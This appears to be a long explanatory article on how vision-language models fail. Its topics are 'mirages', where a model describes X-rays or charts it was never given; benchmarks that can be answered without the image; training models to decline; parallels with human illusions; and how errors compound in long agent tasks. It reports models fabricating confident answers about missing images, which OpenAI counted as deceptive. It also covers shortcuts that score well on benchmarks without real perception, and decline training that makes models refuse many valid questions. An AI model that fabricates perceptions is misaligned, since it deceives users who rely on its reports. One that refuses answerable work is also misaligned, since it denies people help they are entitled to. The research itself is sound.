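ReXVQA is a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues took a small language model (3 billion parameters) that cannot process images and trained it on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions with the X-rays removed. On questions held back from training, it outperformed all the leading vision-language models they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Its explanations described findings on X-rays and were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

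This is strong evidence that many of the benchmark's answers can be worked out from the wording of the questions or the pattern of the answers. The language model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the answers in its original training. The result also shows that a convincing description of an X-ray does not prove that a model saw one. It does not show that such a model can read X-rays better than a doctor, since the model could not read them at all and the radiologists presumably had not practised on 100,000 of the questions. Nor does it show whether the vision-language models used the same clues.

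### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that can be answered without the image, people who build benchmarks often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with simply leaving the image out. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 academic subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

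Telling a model to guess without the image identifies only some of the questions it can answer that way, so a benchmark that passes this check may still contain many such questions.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 reasons differently when it behaves as if an image were present than when it knowingly guesses. In the first case, it may pick up hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when guessing. Mentioning a benchmark's name raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which fits the idea that models have learned benchmark-specific patterns. But the instruction to guess also asked GPT-5.1 to give its reasons, which may also have changed its answers. The researchers did not examine the model's internal workings, and they describe their explanation as an inference.

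### Why OpenAI's test gave a much lower rate

OpenAI measured the same behaviour before Asadi and colleagues named it. For the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Yet Asadi and colleagues list GPT-5 among the models with mirage rates above 60%.

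GPT-5's training probably explains much of the disagreement. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that earlier models made up answers when an image was missing. OpenAI therefore removed important content from some training requests and rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it could not complete the task. Chart questions without charts closely resemble those requests, while a question about the moon or a handwritten note may resemble them less.

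The two tests also counted different things. OpenAI counted the answers it classified as deceptive, while Asadi and colleagues counted every answer that neither mentioned the missing image nor showed doubt. OpenAI's figure is for GPT-5 when it reasons before answering, but some of the Phantom-0 runs used little or no reasoning. Running both tests on the same version of GPT-5 would show how much each difference matters.

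Later models did worse. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, the missing-image results depend on how strictly the prompt fixed the form of the answer:

| Instructions about the answer's form | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |
| Strict (for example, "Only output an integer") | 34.3% | 88.8% |

These figures count any attempt to answer, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's 9%. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 prioritized following the strict instructions over declining to answer. This explains the jump from 54% to 88.8%, but not the higher rate under lenient instructions. Between the same two models, OpenAI's estimate of deception in ordinary use fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so a model can evidently become more honest in general while making up more answers about missing images.

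### Why models answer anyway

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train vision-language models. In training, the model receives an image v and a question x, and training adjusts its weights to make the right answer a more probable. If the question already makes the answer predictable, a model that ignores the image does almost as well as one that uses it. The difference between the lowest average training losses that the two can reach is

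H(a | x) − H(a | x, v)

where H is the uncertainty (entropy) that remains about the answer, given what stands after the bar. Suppose 95% of the bananas in the training images are yellow, 5% are black, and the image always settles which. Then looking at the image lowers the average loss by 0.29 bits per question. If half the bananas were black, it would lower the loss by a full bit. Training therefore rewards a model less for using the image when the answers are predictable.

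Ordinary training also never includes a missing image, so nothing in it determines what the model should do without one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model answers as if it were averaging over the images it would expect:

p(a | x, no image) = Σ p(a | x, v) · p̂(v | x)

The sum runs over possible images, and p̂(v | x) is how likely each image is, given the question. On this account, invented medical images would tend to show disease because images get into training collections when they show something noteworthy. But the averaging is an assumption that nobody has confirmed by looking inside a model. OpenAI's description of GPT-5 also shows that at least one leading developer did train its model on cases where images were missing.

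*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that language models also guess because training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a question has five options, and a right answer scores one point while a wrong answer or "I can't see an image" scores zero. Guessing then scores 0.2 points on average, while declining scores none. Deducting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer would remove the advantage, since 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0. OpenAI likewise wrote in its GPT-5 launch post that reasoning models may learn to be overconfident because this earns a high reward in training.

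### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues tested a two-stage remedy. They first trained the projection layer, which passes image information to the language model, to match each question with its correct image rather than with wrong ones. They then trained the language model on four versions of every question. One version had the correct image and the usual answer. The other three had a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another X-ray) or a wrong image of a different kind, and trained the model to decline to answer.

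They trained ten open models this way, some of them more than once with different random starting points, for 15 training runs in total. On 1,000 new questions, the models gave mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the black and wrong images before this training and 2.9% to 18.1% after it. The automated judge tended to overcount mirages, so the true rates are probably lower in both cases. The test used black images rather than leaving the image out, and a model may treat the two differently.

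The training also made models decline questions they could have answered. Across four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, false refusals on correct images rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%, with a range of 3.5% to 25.0%. The runs with the fewest mirages had the most false refusals. In the most extreme case, one run of InternVL3-8B cut mirages from 70.7% to 2.9% but refused 44.3% of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Developers can shift this balance after training by making the first word of a refusal less likely. In one run of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this reduced false refusals from 29.2% to 10.0%, with a mirage rate of 10.3%.

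Further experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B support the idea that models answer because nobody has taught them when to decline. Training it further on correct images alone raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. When the researchers added black images to the training, the model stopped producing mirages for black images but still produced them for 91.6% of wrong images. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images left the rate at 77.3%. The model seems to have learned to decline mostly for the kinds of image its training paired with refusals. The full training also made it much less sensitive to instructions. Telling the original model to answer directly raised its mirage rate to 89.9%, while the same instruction raised the fully trained model's rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

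Instructing the untrained model to decline when the image didn't support an answer lowered its mirage rate to 7.0%, but the model then refused 38.0% of valid questions. Detectors can also screen out unsuitable images or, like Mirage Probes, check the model's internal activations for signs of a mirage.

Wrong images of the same kind as the correct one remained the hardest case. Averaged over the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training cut mirages from 73.9% to 0.4% for black images, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% for these wrong images. An agent would face the same problem if it received an outdated screenshot of the right website. In the cartridge example, if the program had sent an earlier screenshot of the same shop, the model would have had to notice that the page did not match the step it had reached.

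## How machine misperception compares with human misperception

A model that describes an X-ray it wasn't given fills the gap with what the image would be likely to show. Expectations also shape what people see. In the nineteenth century, the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that perception is a kind of unconscious inference. A small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the eye, so the brain must work out which scene probably produced it. It relies on assumptions that usually hold, and illusions can occur when they don't. If a vision-language model's errors arose in the same way, research on human sight would help predict them.

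### Perception as inference

The modern version of Helmholtz's idea uses Bayes' rule. If s is a possible scene and v is what the eye receives, then

p(s | v) ∝ p(v | s) · p(s)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior p(s) is how probable the scene was before the person looked. The likelihood p(v | s) is how probable that scene makes the visual signal. Their product determines the posterior p(s | v), how probable the scene is after looking.

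Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, use a simple case in which someone estimates a length from a noisy measurement x:

estimate = (τ_x · x + τ_p · m) / (τ_x + τ_p)

Here m is the length the person expects on average, and τ_x and τ_p are the precisions of the measurement and the prior (precision is 1 divided by the variance). Suppose the lines in an experiment average 6 cm, the measurement is 10 cm, and the measurement is three times as precise as the prior. The best estimate is 9 cm. If blur makes the two equally precise, the best estimate drops to 8 cm. Using the prior biases these estimates towards the average but reduces the mean squared error, by a quarter in the 9 cm case.

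People's estimates drift towards the middle of the range they have seen. Ma and colleagues gave nine language models similar tasks, and Llama-4 Maverick's estimates of the ratio between two lines drifted in the same way. Because a simple habit of giving middling answers could have the same effect, they also checked whether the models relied more on the prior when the images were blurrier or the context held more earlier examples. More accurate models generally showed stronger signs of Bayesian behaviour. GPT-5 Mini was an exception, since it was almost perfect with text but poor at combining text with images.

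### The language prior as a Bayesian prior

In that experiment, the models could form a prior from earlier examples in their context. The language prior, what a model expects from the text alone, fits the same formula. For the next word w, the image v, the question x and the text so far y,

p(w | v, x, y) ∝ p(v | w, x, y) · p(w | x, y)

This is true of any consistent set of probabilities, so it doesn't show that a model perceives as people do. The test is whether the model gives the image the right weight. Suppose one pictured dog in 10,000 has five legs, and the visual evidence favours five legs over four by 100 to 1. Four is still the better answer, by about 100 to 1. If the evidence favours five by a million to one, five is the better answer, also by about 100 to 1.

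Someone who can count the legs in a sharp picture has very strong evidence of their number, yet the models that Vo and colleagues tested almost always answered "four". The models may have extracted weaker evidence from the picture, or they may have given too much weight to the prior expectation of four legs. Probes recovered the leg count with 95% accuracy, but this doesn't show which explanation is correct, because evidence that is right 19 times in 20 would not overturn a prior of 10,000 to 1.

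The contents of the priors differ too. Many human visual priors concern light, depth and shape. For example, people tend to assume that light comes from above, so an upside-down photograph of a crater can look like a hill. Language priors concern what people write about things, such as that dogs have four legs. Consistent with this difference, *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models recognised the shapes of familiar objects much better than abstract shapes, while people were nearly perfect with both. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) reports that models can also learn about the visual world from text alone, but it describes what they learn as implicit knowledge, not as a Bayesian prior.

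### Illusions and altered illusions

A visual illusion persists even when the viewer knows the truth. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines are the same length, but the one with fins spread outwards at its ends looks longer than the one with arrowheads. It still looks longer after the viewer has measured both.

Vision-language models often give the same wrong answers about visual illusions as people do, but they may only be recognising the pictures, because famous illusions appear online with their explanations. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) altered ten famous illusions so that they no longer had the illusory effect. For instance, he gave the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion very different lengths. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini recognised the real illusions, but they also treated most of the altered pictures and some plain control images as illusions. When the question began "In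 the following visual illusion", they treated nearly all the altered pictures as illusions. Ullman concluded that the models were probably matching pictures to similar ones from training rather than reproducing the failures of human sight.

He scored both "the red circle is bigger" and "it looks bigger, but they are the same size" as human-like responses to an illusion, so the test can't show whether the models misjudged the sizes.

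In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version with 27 illusions and 15 models. They altered each illusion so that the correct answer changed, for example by making two equal circles unequal. They also made matching controls without the surrounding elements that cause the illusion. A model got credit only if it correctly answered both a question, such as "Are they the same?", and its opposite. The table shows the percentage correct for four of the models.

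| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5 | 20.9 | 92.1 | 50.2 | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 0.23 |

R is the change in accuracy on the illusions divided by the change on the controls. For GPT-5 it is 87.3/44.3, or 1.97, so altering an illusion lowered accuracy about twice as much as altering a control picture. GPT-5's error is roughly the reverse of the human one. People misjudge the original illusion but notice when the circles really differ, while GPT-5 was right about the original and kept the same answer after the change.

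Memory does not fully explain the errors, because GPT-5 also missed almost half of the altered controls. Its accuracy on these controls fell as the alteration grew stronger, although a bigger difference should be easier to see. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the altered illusions than on the originals, so the models don't all fail in the same way.

Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On size illusions, this raised GPT-5's accuracy by 64 points on altered pictures and lowered it by 84 points on the originals. They take this to mean that GPT-5 can detect the difference once it stops relying on memory. But a model that had merely switched from answering "same" to "different" would produce much the same result.

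Photographs of real scenes are harder to memorise than textbook figures. *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) collected 650 such photographs that had misled people at first glance. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61.4% of the questions about them correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 59.2%. The models struggled, but these scores don't measure how often their wrong answers matched the human ones.

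### Illusory answers that follow the picture

Newer models give stronger evidence of a human-like effect. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Some pictures reversed the elements that cause the illusion, for example by swapping the fins on the Müller-Lyer lines, and others left them out. When a question asked which of two things looked longer, larger or lighter, he calculated

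D = answers for the illusory side / all answers that chose a side

A model that always chose the top line would score 0.5, because the reversal moves the illusion to the other side. Sonnet with reasoning on scored 0.81 on neutral questions and 0.85 when the prompt said the lines were equal and asked which looked longer "even so". People likewise still see the illusion after they learn that the lines are equal.

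The effect also persisted when the prompt falsely claimed that the shorter-looking line was slightly longer. Of the answers that chose a side, 81 to 87% still went with the illusion. On control images, by contrast, Sonnet followed the false statement 84% of the time.

For other pictures, recognition seems the better explanation. Both models reported a triangle in a version of the Kanizsa figure in which people would not see one, and movement in versions of two motion illusions that should look still. Sonnet also showed no consistent effect for the famous Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer to people.

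When Watanabe asked which line was actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. Someone judging by eye would find it much harder to ignore how the lines look. But the two lines in his illusion pictures were always equal, so a model could do just as well by remembering the textbook answer. Only the controls included real differences in length, so he didn't test whether Sonnet would notice a real difference inside an illusion.

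In the Müller-Lyer tests, the models gave the same answer that people typically give, and some of the same conditions affected it. The cause is still unclear. Watanabe notes that the models may have learned how people describe the appearance of such figures. He collected no human data and tested models from only one company.

### An illusion the models could not name

Using a less familiar illusion reduces the chance that models answer from memory. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) used a short sloping line beside a column of 11 dots. If extended, the line would hit the top dot. Only 6 of 131 people chose that dot, and the average answer was between the fourth and fifth dots. Five vision-language models also answered too low, and were right in only 2 of 299 trials. In a separate check, four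 models failed to name the illusion in any of 80 attempts.

The right answer was at the end of the column, so almost any mistake by a model would be in the same direction as people's and look like the same error. On the researchers' scale, the top dot scores 0 and the bottom dot 10, so a model that always chose the middle dot would average 5. People averaged 4.15, compared with 4.91 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 4.95 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 5.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

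The researchers also used probes on Qwen2.5-VL-32B's vision encoder to recover the line's angle, with an average error of about 2 degrees, so the encoder had kept the information. They then checked which digit the language model ranked highest at each of its 64 layers. The correct "1" ranked highest around layers 35 to 45, but "5" replaced it in the later layers. They conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder recorded, perhaps because it learned from people's descriptions of what they saw.

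I find the encoder result more convincing than the layer result, because the digit 1 is common in text and might rank highest in the middle layers whatever the picture showed. Placing the correct dot in the middle of the column, as the researchers suggest for future work, would help with both problems.

### Binding colours to shapes

A picture of a red square beside a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue square beside a red circle. To tell the pictures apart, an observer has to bind each colour to the right shape. The psychologist Anne Treisman proposed that people do this by attending to one location at a time. When people are rushed or distracted, they sometimes combine the colour of one object with the shape of another. Treisman and Hilary Schmidt described these errors, called illusory conjunctions, in 1982.

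*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models share people's difficulty in finding an object defined by a combination of features. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models to find a target among 4 to 50 other objects. When the target was a green circle among red ones, the models were always right. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, neither colour nor shape alone could identify it. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell steeply as the researchers added more. People show a similar pattern when they must answer quickly.

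Crowding alone can't explain this, because extra objects didn't hurt performance when the target had a unique colour. Campbell and colleagues also asked the models to list every object in scenes that differed in how easily features could be confused. The researchers measured this by counting sets of three objects in which one pair shares a colour and another pair shares a shape. For example, in a set with a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, a binding error could lead a model to report a yellow X that isn't there. The models made more errors in scenes with more of these sets.

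Binding errors are more alike in models and people than most illusions are, because models and hurried people make them under similar conditions. The similarity weakens when people have more time, since they can then inspect the objects one by one. A vision-language model processes all the patches of an image in parallel, with no explicit step that selects a location, according to *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026). The models in the listing test wrote their answers one object at a time and still made errors.

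The mechanisms may be partly similar. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that models track objects with internal labels based on position, and traced binding errors to failures of these labels. Location therefore matters both in these models and in Treisman's theory of human perception, although her theory also requires attention to move from place to place. The models in the 2024 study are old, but *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) still describes vision-language models as markedly worse at binding than the brain, especially in cluttered scenes.

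### Inattentional blindness

People can also miss something in plain view because they are concentrating on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people watching a film counted basketball passes while a person in a gorilla suit walked through the scene. About half missed the gorilla, as *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) recounts. Expertise doesn't prevent this. In a later study, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a matchbox-sized picture of a gorilla, though many had looked straight at it.

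Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, ran a similar test on four models. He added a star or a faint disc to chest images and asked the models either to count the ribs or to describe everything they saw. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but nearly always did when describing the image. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it 54% of the time while counting. The experiment used only 12 base images, of which two were duplicates and two were not X-rays, but removing these did not change the direction of the results.

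One objection is that the models were following instructions, since nobody had asked about a star. Shin replies that people in the gorilla experiment also miss the gorilla while following an instruction to count. That is true, but those people also can't report the gorilla when asked about it afterwards. A model that leaves out the star may have registered it and treated it as irrelevant to a question about ribs.

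Shin's experiments with written cases support this simpler explanation. The models read descriptions of patients who had a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening problem. When the prompt asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the other problem in only 8% of cases, compared with almost 100% when it was told to report every significant finding. GPT-4o was reading text, so the omission doesn't depend on vision.

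A fairer test would ask the model about the star after it had counted the ribs. Even then, the conditions would match only loosely, because the image would still be in the model's context, while the viewers' film has ended. People notice more when their main task is easier, according to *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025), and Shin's models left out less in driving cases than in medical ones. But the hazards in the driving cases were also more noticeable, so the difficulty of the task may not explain the difference. Shin attributes the omissions to how the prompt limits the report, not to a human-like limit on attention.

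### Anton syndrome and mirages

The closest human parallel to a mirage is Anton syndrome, a rare condition that usually follows a stroke. Damage to the part of the brain that processes vision leaves patients blind, but they confabulate, giving sincere-sounding descriptions that are not based on sight.

Models can describe images that do not exist, much as some blind patients claim that they can see. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between models' descriptions of nonexistent images, known as mirages, and their descriptions of real ones. The patients keep claiming to see despite clear evidence that they are blind, whereas a single sentence in the prompt can change a model's behaviour. In experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, an instruction to decline removed most of one model's mirages.

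Research on the models' internal activations also suggests that they may detect when an image is missing. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, replaced images with plain black ones and tested nine open models. In every model, a probe trained on the activations could identify whether the image was black with at least 99% accuracy. Yet in 28.1% of 9,000 cases, the models invented an answer even though the black image had clearly changed the probabilities of their next words. That share ranged from about 15% to 36% under other reasonable thresholds for a clear change.

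A probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to decide how to answer. The images were also black rather than missing. Still, the results suggest that the models did not invent answers simply because they failed to detect that the image was blank. Qwen3-VL declined to answer in 93 to 98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B gave an answer in 72%. Larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 invented answers more often than smaller ones, so the tendency does not necessarily disappear as models become more capable.

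## How errors build up along a chain of reasoning

An agent that misreads one screenshot may carry the mistake through the rest of the task. Even if it reads every screenshot correctly, it can still make a mistake in one of its many inferences or actions. How badly such errors affect a long task depends on how often they occur, whether the agent corrects them, and whether one error makes the next more likely.

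### If every error is final

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and never corrects an error. Its chance of completing t steps without an error is p^t. Setting this equal to a success rate s and solving for the number of steps gives the agent's horizon:

H_s = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step (p) | Steps until success falls to 50% | Chance of 100 steps without an error |
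| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 99% |

When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a debate at New York University in March 2023 that language models are "doomed" because their errors compound. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. Training can make e smaller, but as long as e stays above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong. LeCun (2024) repeated the argument in a talk at Harvard, and he was still calling these models doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

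The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) lists them: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model can never undo an error. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

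The argument does not need errors to be independent, though. If e_i is the chance that token i spoils an answer that was fine until then, the probability of a correct answer is exactly (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2)…(1 − e_n) either way. This product is sure to shrink exponentially if the e_i stay above some fixed level, but many tokens, such as the second half of a long word, carry almost no risk.

The assumption that errors can't be corrected is more doubtful. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model can write a wrong intermediate answer and then revise it. Only the final answer in a chain of thought has to be right, and an earlier error doesn't necessarily make that answer wrong.

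### What recovery changes

Suppose an agent that is on track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and an agent that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r. If q_t is the chance of being on track after t steps, then

q_(t+1) = (1 − e) · q_t + r · (1 − q_t)

The first term covers agents that stay on track and the second covers those that return. In the long run q stops changing, at

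q = r / (r + e)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, this is 0.1/0.11, or about 91%. The agent's chance of being on track gets close to this level within about 30 steps and stays there however long the task lasts. Without recovery, the chance is 37% at step 100 and keeps falling towards zero.

The two percentages measure different things. Even with recovery, the agent gets through 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. How much an error matters in a given task depends on whether the agent can repair it. For example, the agent can rewrite a wrong line in a calculation but can't unsend an email.

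Both calculations assume that e stays the same throughout the task. Experiments suggest that it can rise.

### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task in which every step is easy. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct totals after those two words are 88 and 57. The prompt supplies both the facts and the plan, so the model only has to carry out the plan.

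A wrong total at turn 5 will usually make the later totals wrong too, even if the model adds correctly from then on. To exclude these inherited errors, the researchers also measured turn accuracy, the share of turns in which the model correctly updated its previous total, whether or not that total was right.

The first tests used seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters and answered without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, this would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but they had difficulty doing both while keeping track of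 a total.

Turn accuracy might fall because the context gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers in the same format that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured turn accuracy at turn 100. The altered histories were equally long, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

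Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of injected errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models overcame the length effect but not self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they got worse as the researchers added errors.

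The proposed explanation is that models are trained to write the most likely continuation of their context, and a list full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. Larger models are better at this prediction, which would explain why size doesn't help. Sinha and colleagues contrast the models with people, who usually improve with practice. But they didn't test any people, and someone who has just made a mistake may also get flustered and make another.

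### Why reasoning models escaped

Reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, did not show the effect. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, may weaken its tendency to continue the pattern in its context. The other is that the software deleted each chain of thought before the next turn, and the models did not refer back to their earlier answers when they reasoned.

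Telling ordinary models to think step by step did not stop them from self-conditioning. The researchers tested this on Gemma3 models and had to fill the history with artificial reasoning, which makes the result less reliable. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on earlier ones. Telling the model to re-check the total at every turn had mixed results, because the checks used up the context and sometimes contained errors.

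Reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in a single turn. Without reasoning, four large models, including DeepSeek-V3, could not reliably add more than six. With it, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If GPT-5 never corrected itself, this would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 additions. LeCun's formula allows for correct answers this long if e is small enough, so we can learn little from the formula without measuring e.

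Self-conditioning is harder to establish in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures on three agent benchmarks for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They judged that this happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). But an agent might repeat a mistake for another reason, such as misreading the same page each time. To rule this out, researchers would have to edit the agents' histories, as Sinha and colleagues did in the adding task.

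### Old errors and lost counts

Self-conditioning concerns new errors, but an agent also needs to get rid of old ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) studied this with a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, received a record containing a code and two numbers. It had to add the numbers, flag the record if the code had appeared before, and write how many records it had processed so far. Over 20 runs, the model wrote all 8,000 counts correctly.

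At some point after step 100, Serval added 10 to the count in the model's latest answer. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. When every later message stated the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. In the two-state calculation, the recovery rate r was therefore close to 0 without the reminder and close to 1 with it. The instructions may partly explain why the model kept the wrong number, since they asked it to carry the previous value forward.

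Adding text to the context could also make the model miscount. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, the count was wrong in all 20 runs, while errors in the additions did not clearly change. Adding a list of the codes seen so far helped the model recognise duplicates, but the count was still wrong in every run. Developers often add retrieved documents or notes to an agent's context, and a note that helps with one part of a task may harm another.

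In a further 200-step test with irrelevant text, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs. No runs had errors when a reminder of the correct count came before each message, but 19 did when neutral text of the same length took its place. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable, as only four of the 15 runs that received one stayed correct for the rest of the test. The reminders came from Serval's program, which always had the correct count, and an agent at work may have no such source.

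The experiment also shows why a rising error rate can be misleading. The model made more mistakes about duplicates after step 200, but some involved codes it had last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, and gaps that long could not occur near the start. For codes last seen 5 or 40 steps earlier, it missed 7 of 120 duplicates before step 200 and 4 of 100 after. Much of the rise came from the model flagging new codes as duplicates, possibly because there were more old codes to confuse them with.

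### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) gives a formal account of another way a model's own output can mislead it. The problem arises when a model learns to predict other agents' actions and then acts in their place. If those agents could see something the model cannot, their actions carried information that the model's actions lack.

An invented example shows how this works. A model learns from the logs of technicians who repair machines. A warning light tells the technicians which part is broken, but the logs record only the part they ordered. The motor is broken in 60% of cases and the valve in the rest, and the technicians order the right part 95% of the time. For anyone reading a log, an order for a motor is strong evidence:

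p(motor broken | motor ordered) = (0.95 × 0.6) / (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4) ≈ 97%

Now the model takes over, without access to the light, and orders a motor. Its own order says nothing about the machine, so the probability is still what it was before:

p(motor broken | do(order motor)) = 60%

The notation do(…) marks an intervention, an action chosen by whoever is doing the calculation. The model has learned only the first relationship, so after writing the order it continues as if the motor were almost certainly broken.

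Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. They propose treating the model's own actions as interventions, so that the model learns about the task only from the effects of those actions. This requires either a causal model of the task or training signals designed for the purpose. The problem doesn't arise when nothing hidden influenced the actions in the training data, and the researchers don't expect it to significantly affect many practical domains.

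A model's own descriptions can mislead it in the same way as actions can. When a person writes that a button reads "Order placed", they have usually looked at it, so the sentence is good evidence of the button's label. The model in the cartridge example had no such basis for its sentence, but its later reasoning relied on the sentence as heavily as if it had one.

The hidden factor can also be the kind of writer who produced the text. A research summary from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes how a model that predicts a series of actions also implicitly predicts the policy behind them, which can mislead it. On this account, a series of wrong totals would lead the model to assign a higher probability to a careless writer, and therefore to more wrong totals. Self-conditioning fits this explanation well, but Sinha and colleagues measured only the models' answers,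 so their results can't show whether the models inferred anything about a writer.

### Do agents drift away from the usual path?

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for accumulating deviations in more realistic work. The data came from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents use software such as email, calendars and online shops. Twenty-two models, most released in 2025, attempted 108 tasks three times each. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with three complete runs, 515 included both successes and failures. Comparing the successful and failed attempts within a pair holds the model's ability and the task's difficulty constant.

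For each task, Lee identified the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. Lee calls this set, C, the canonical path. If T is the set of tools that a run used, its adherence to the path is

A = |T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|

This is the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either. A run that uses two of three canonical tools and one other tool scores 2/4. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task. On a slightly smaller sample, Lee measured how this gap developed:

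| Share of the run completed | Gap between successful and failed runs |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | −0.002 |
| 25% | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.012 |
| 75% | 0.015 |
| 100% | 0.039 |

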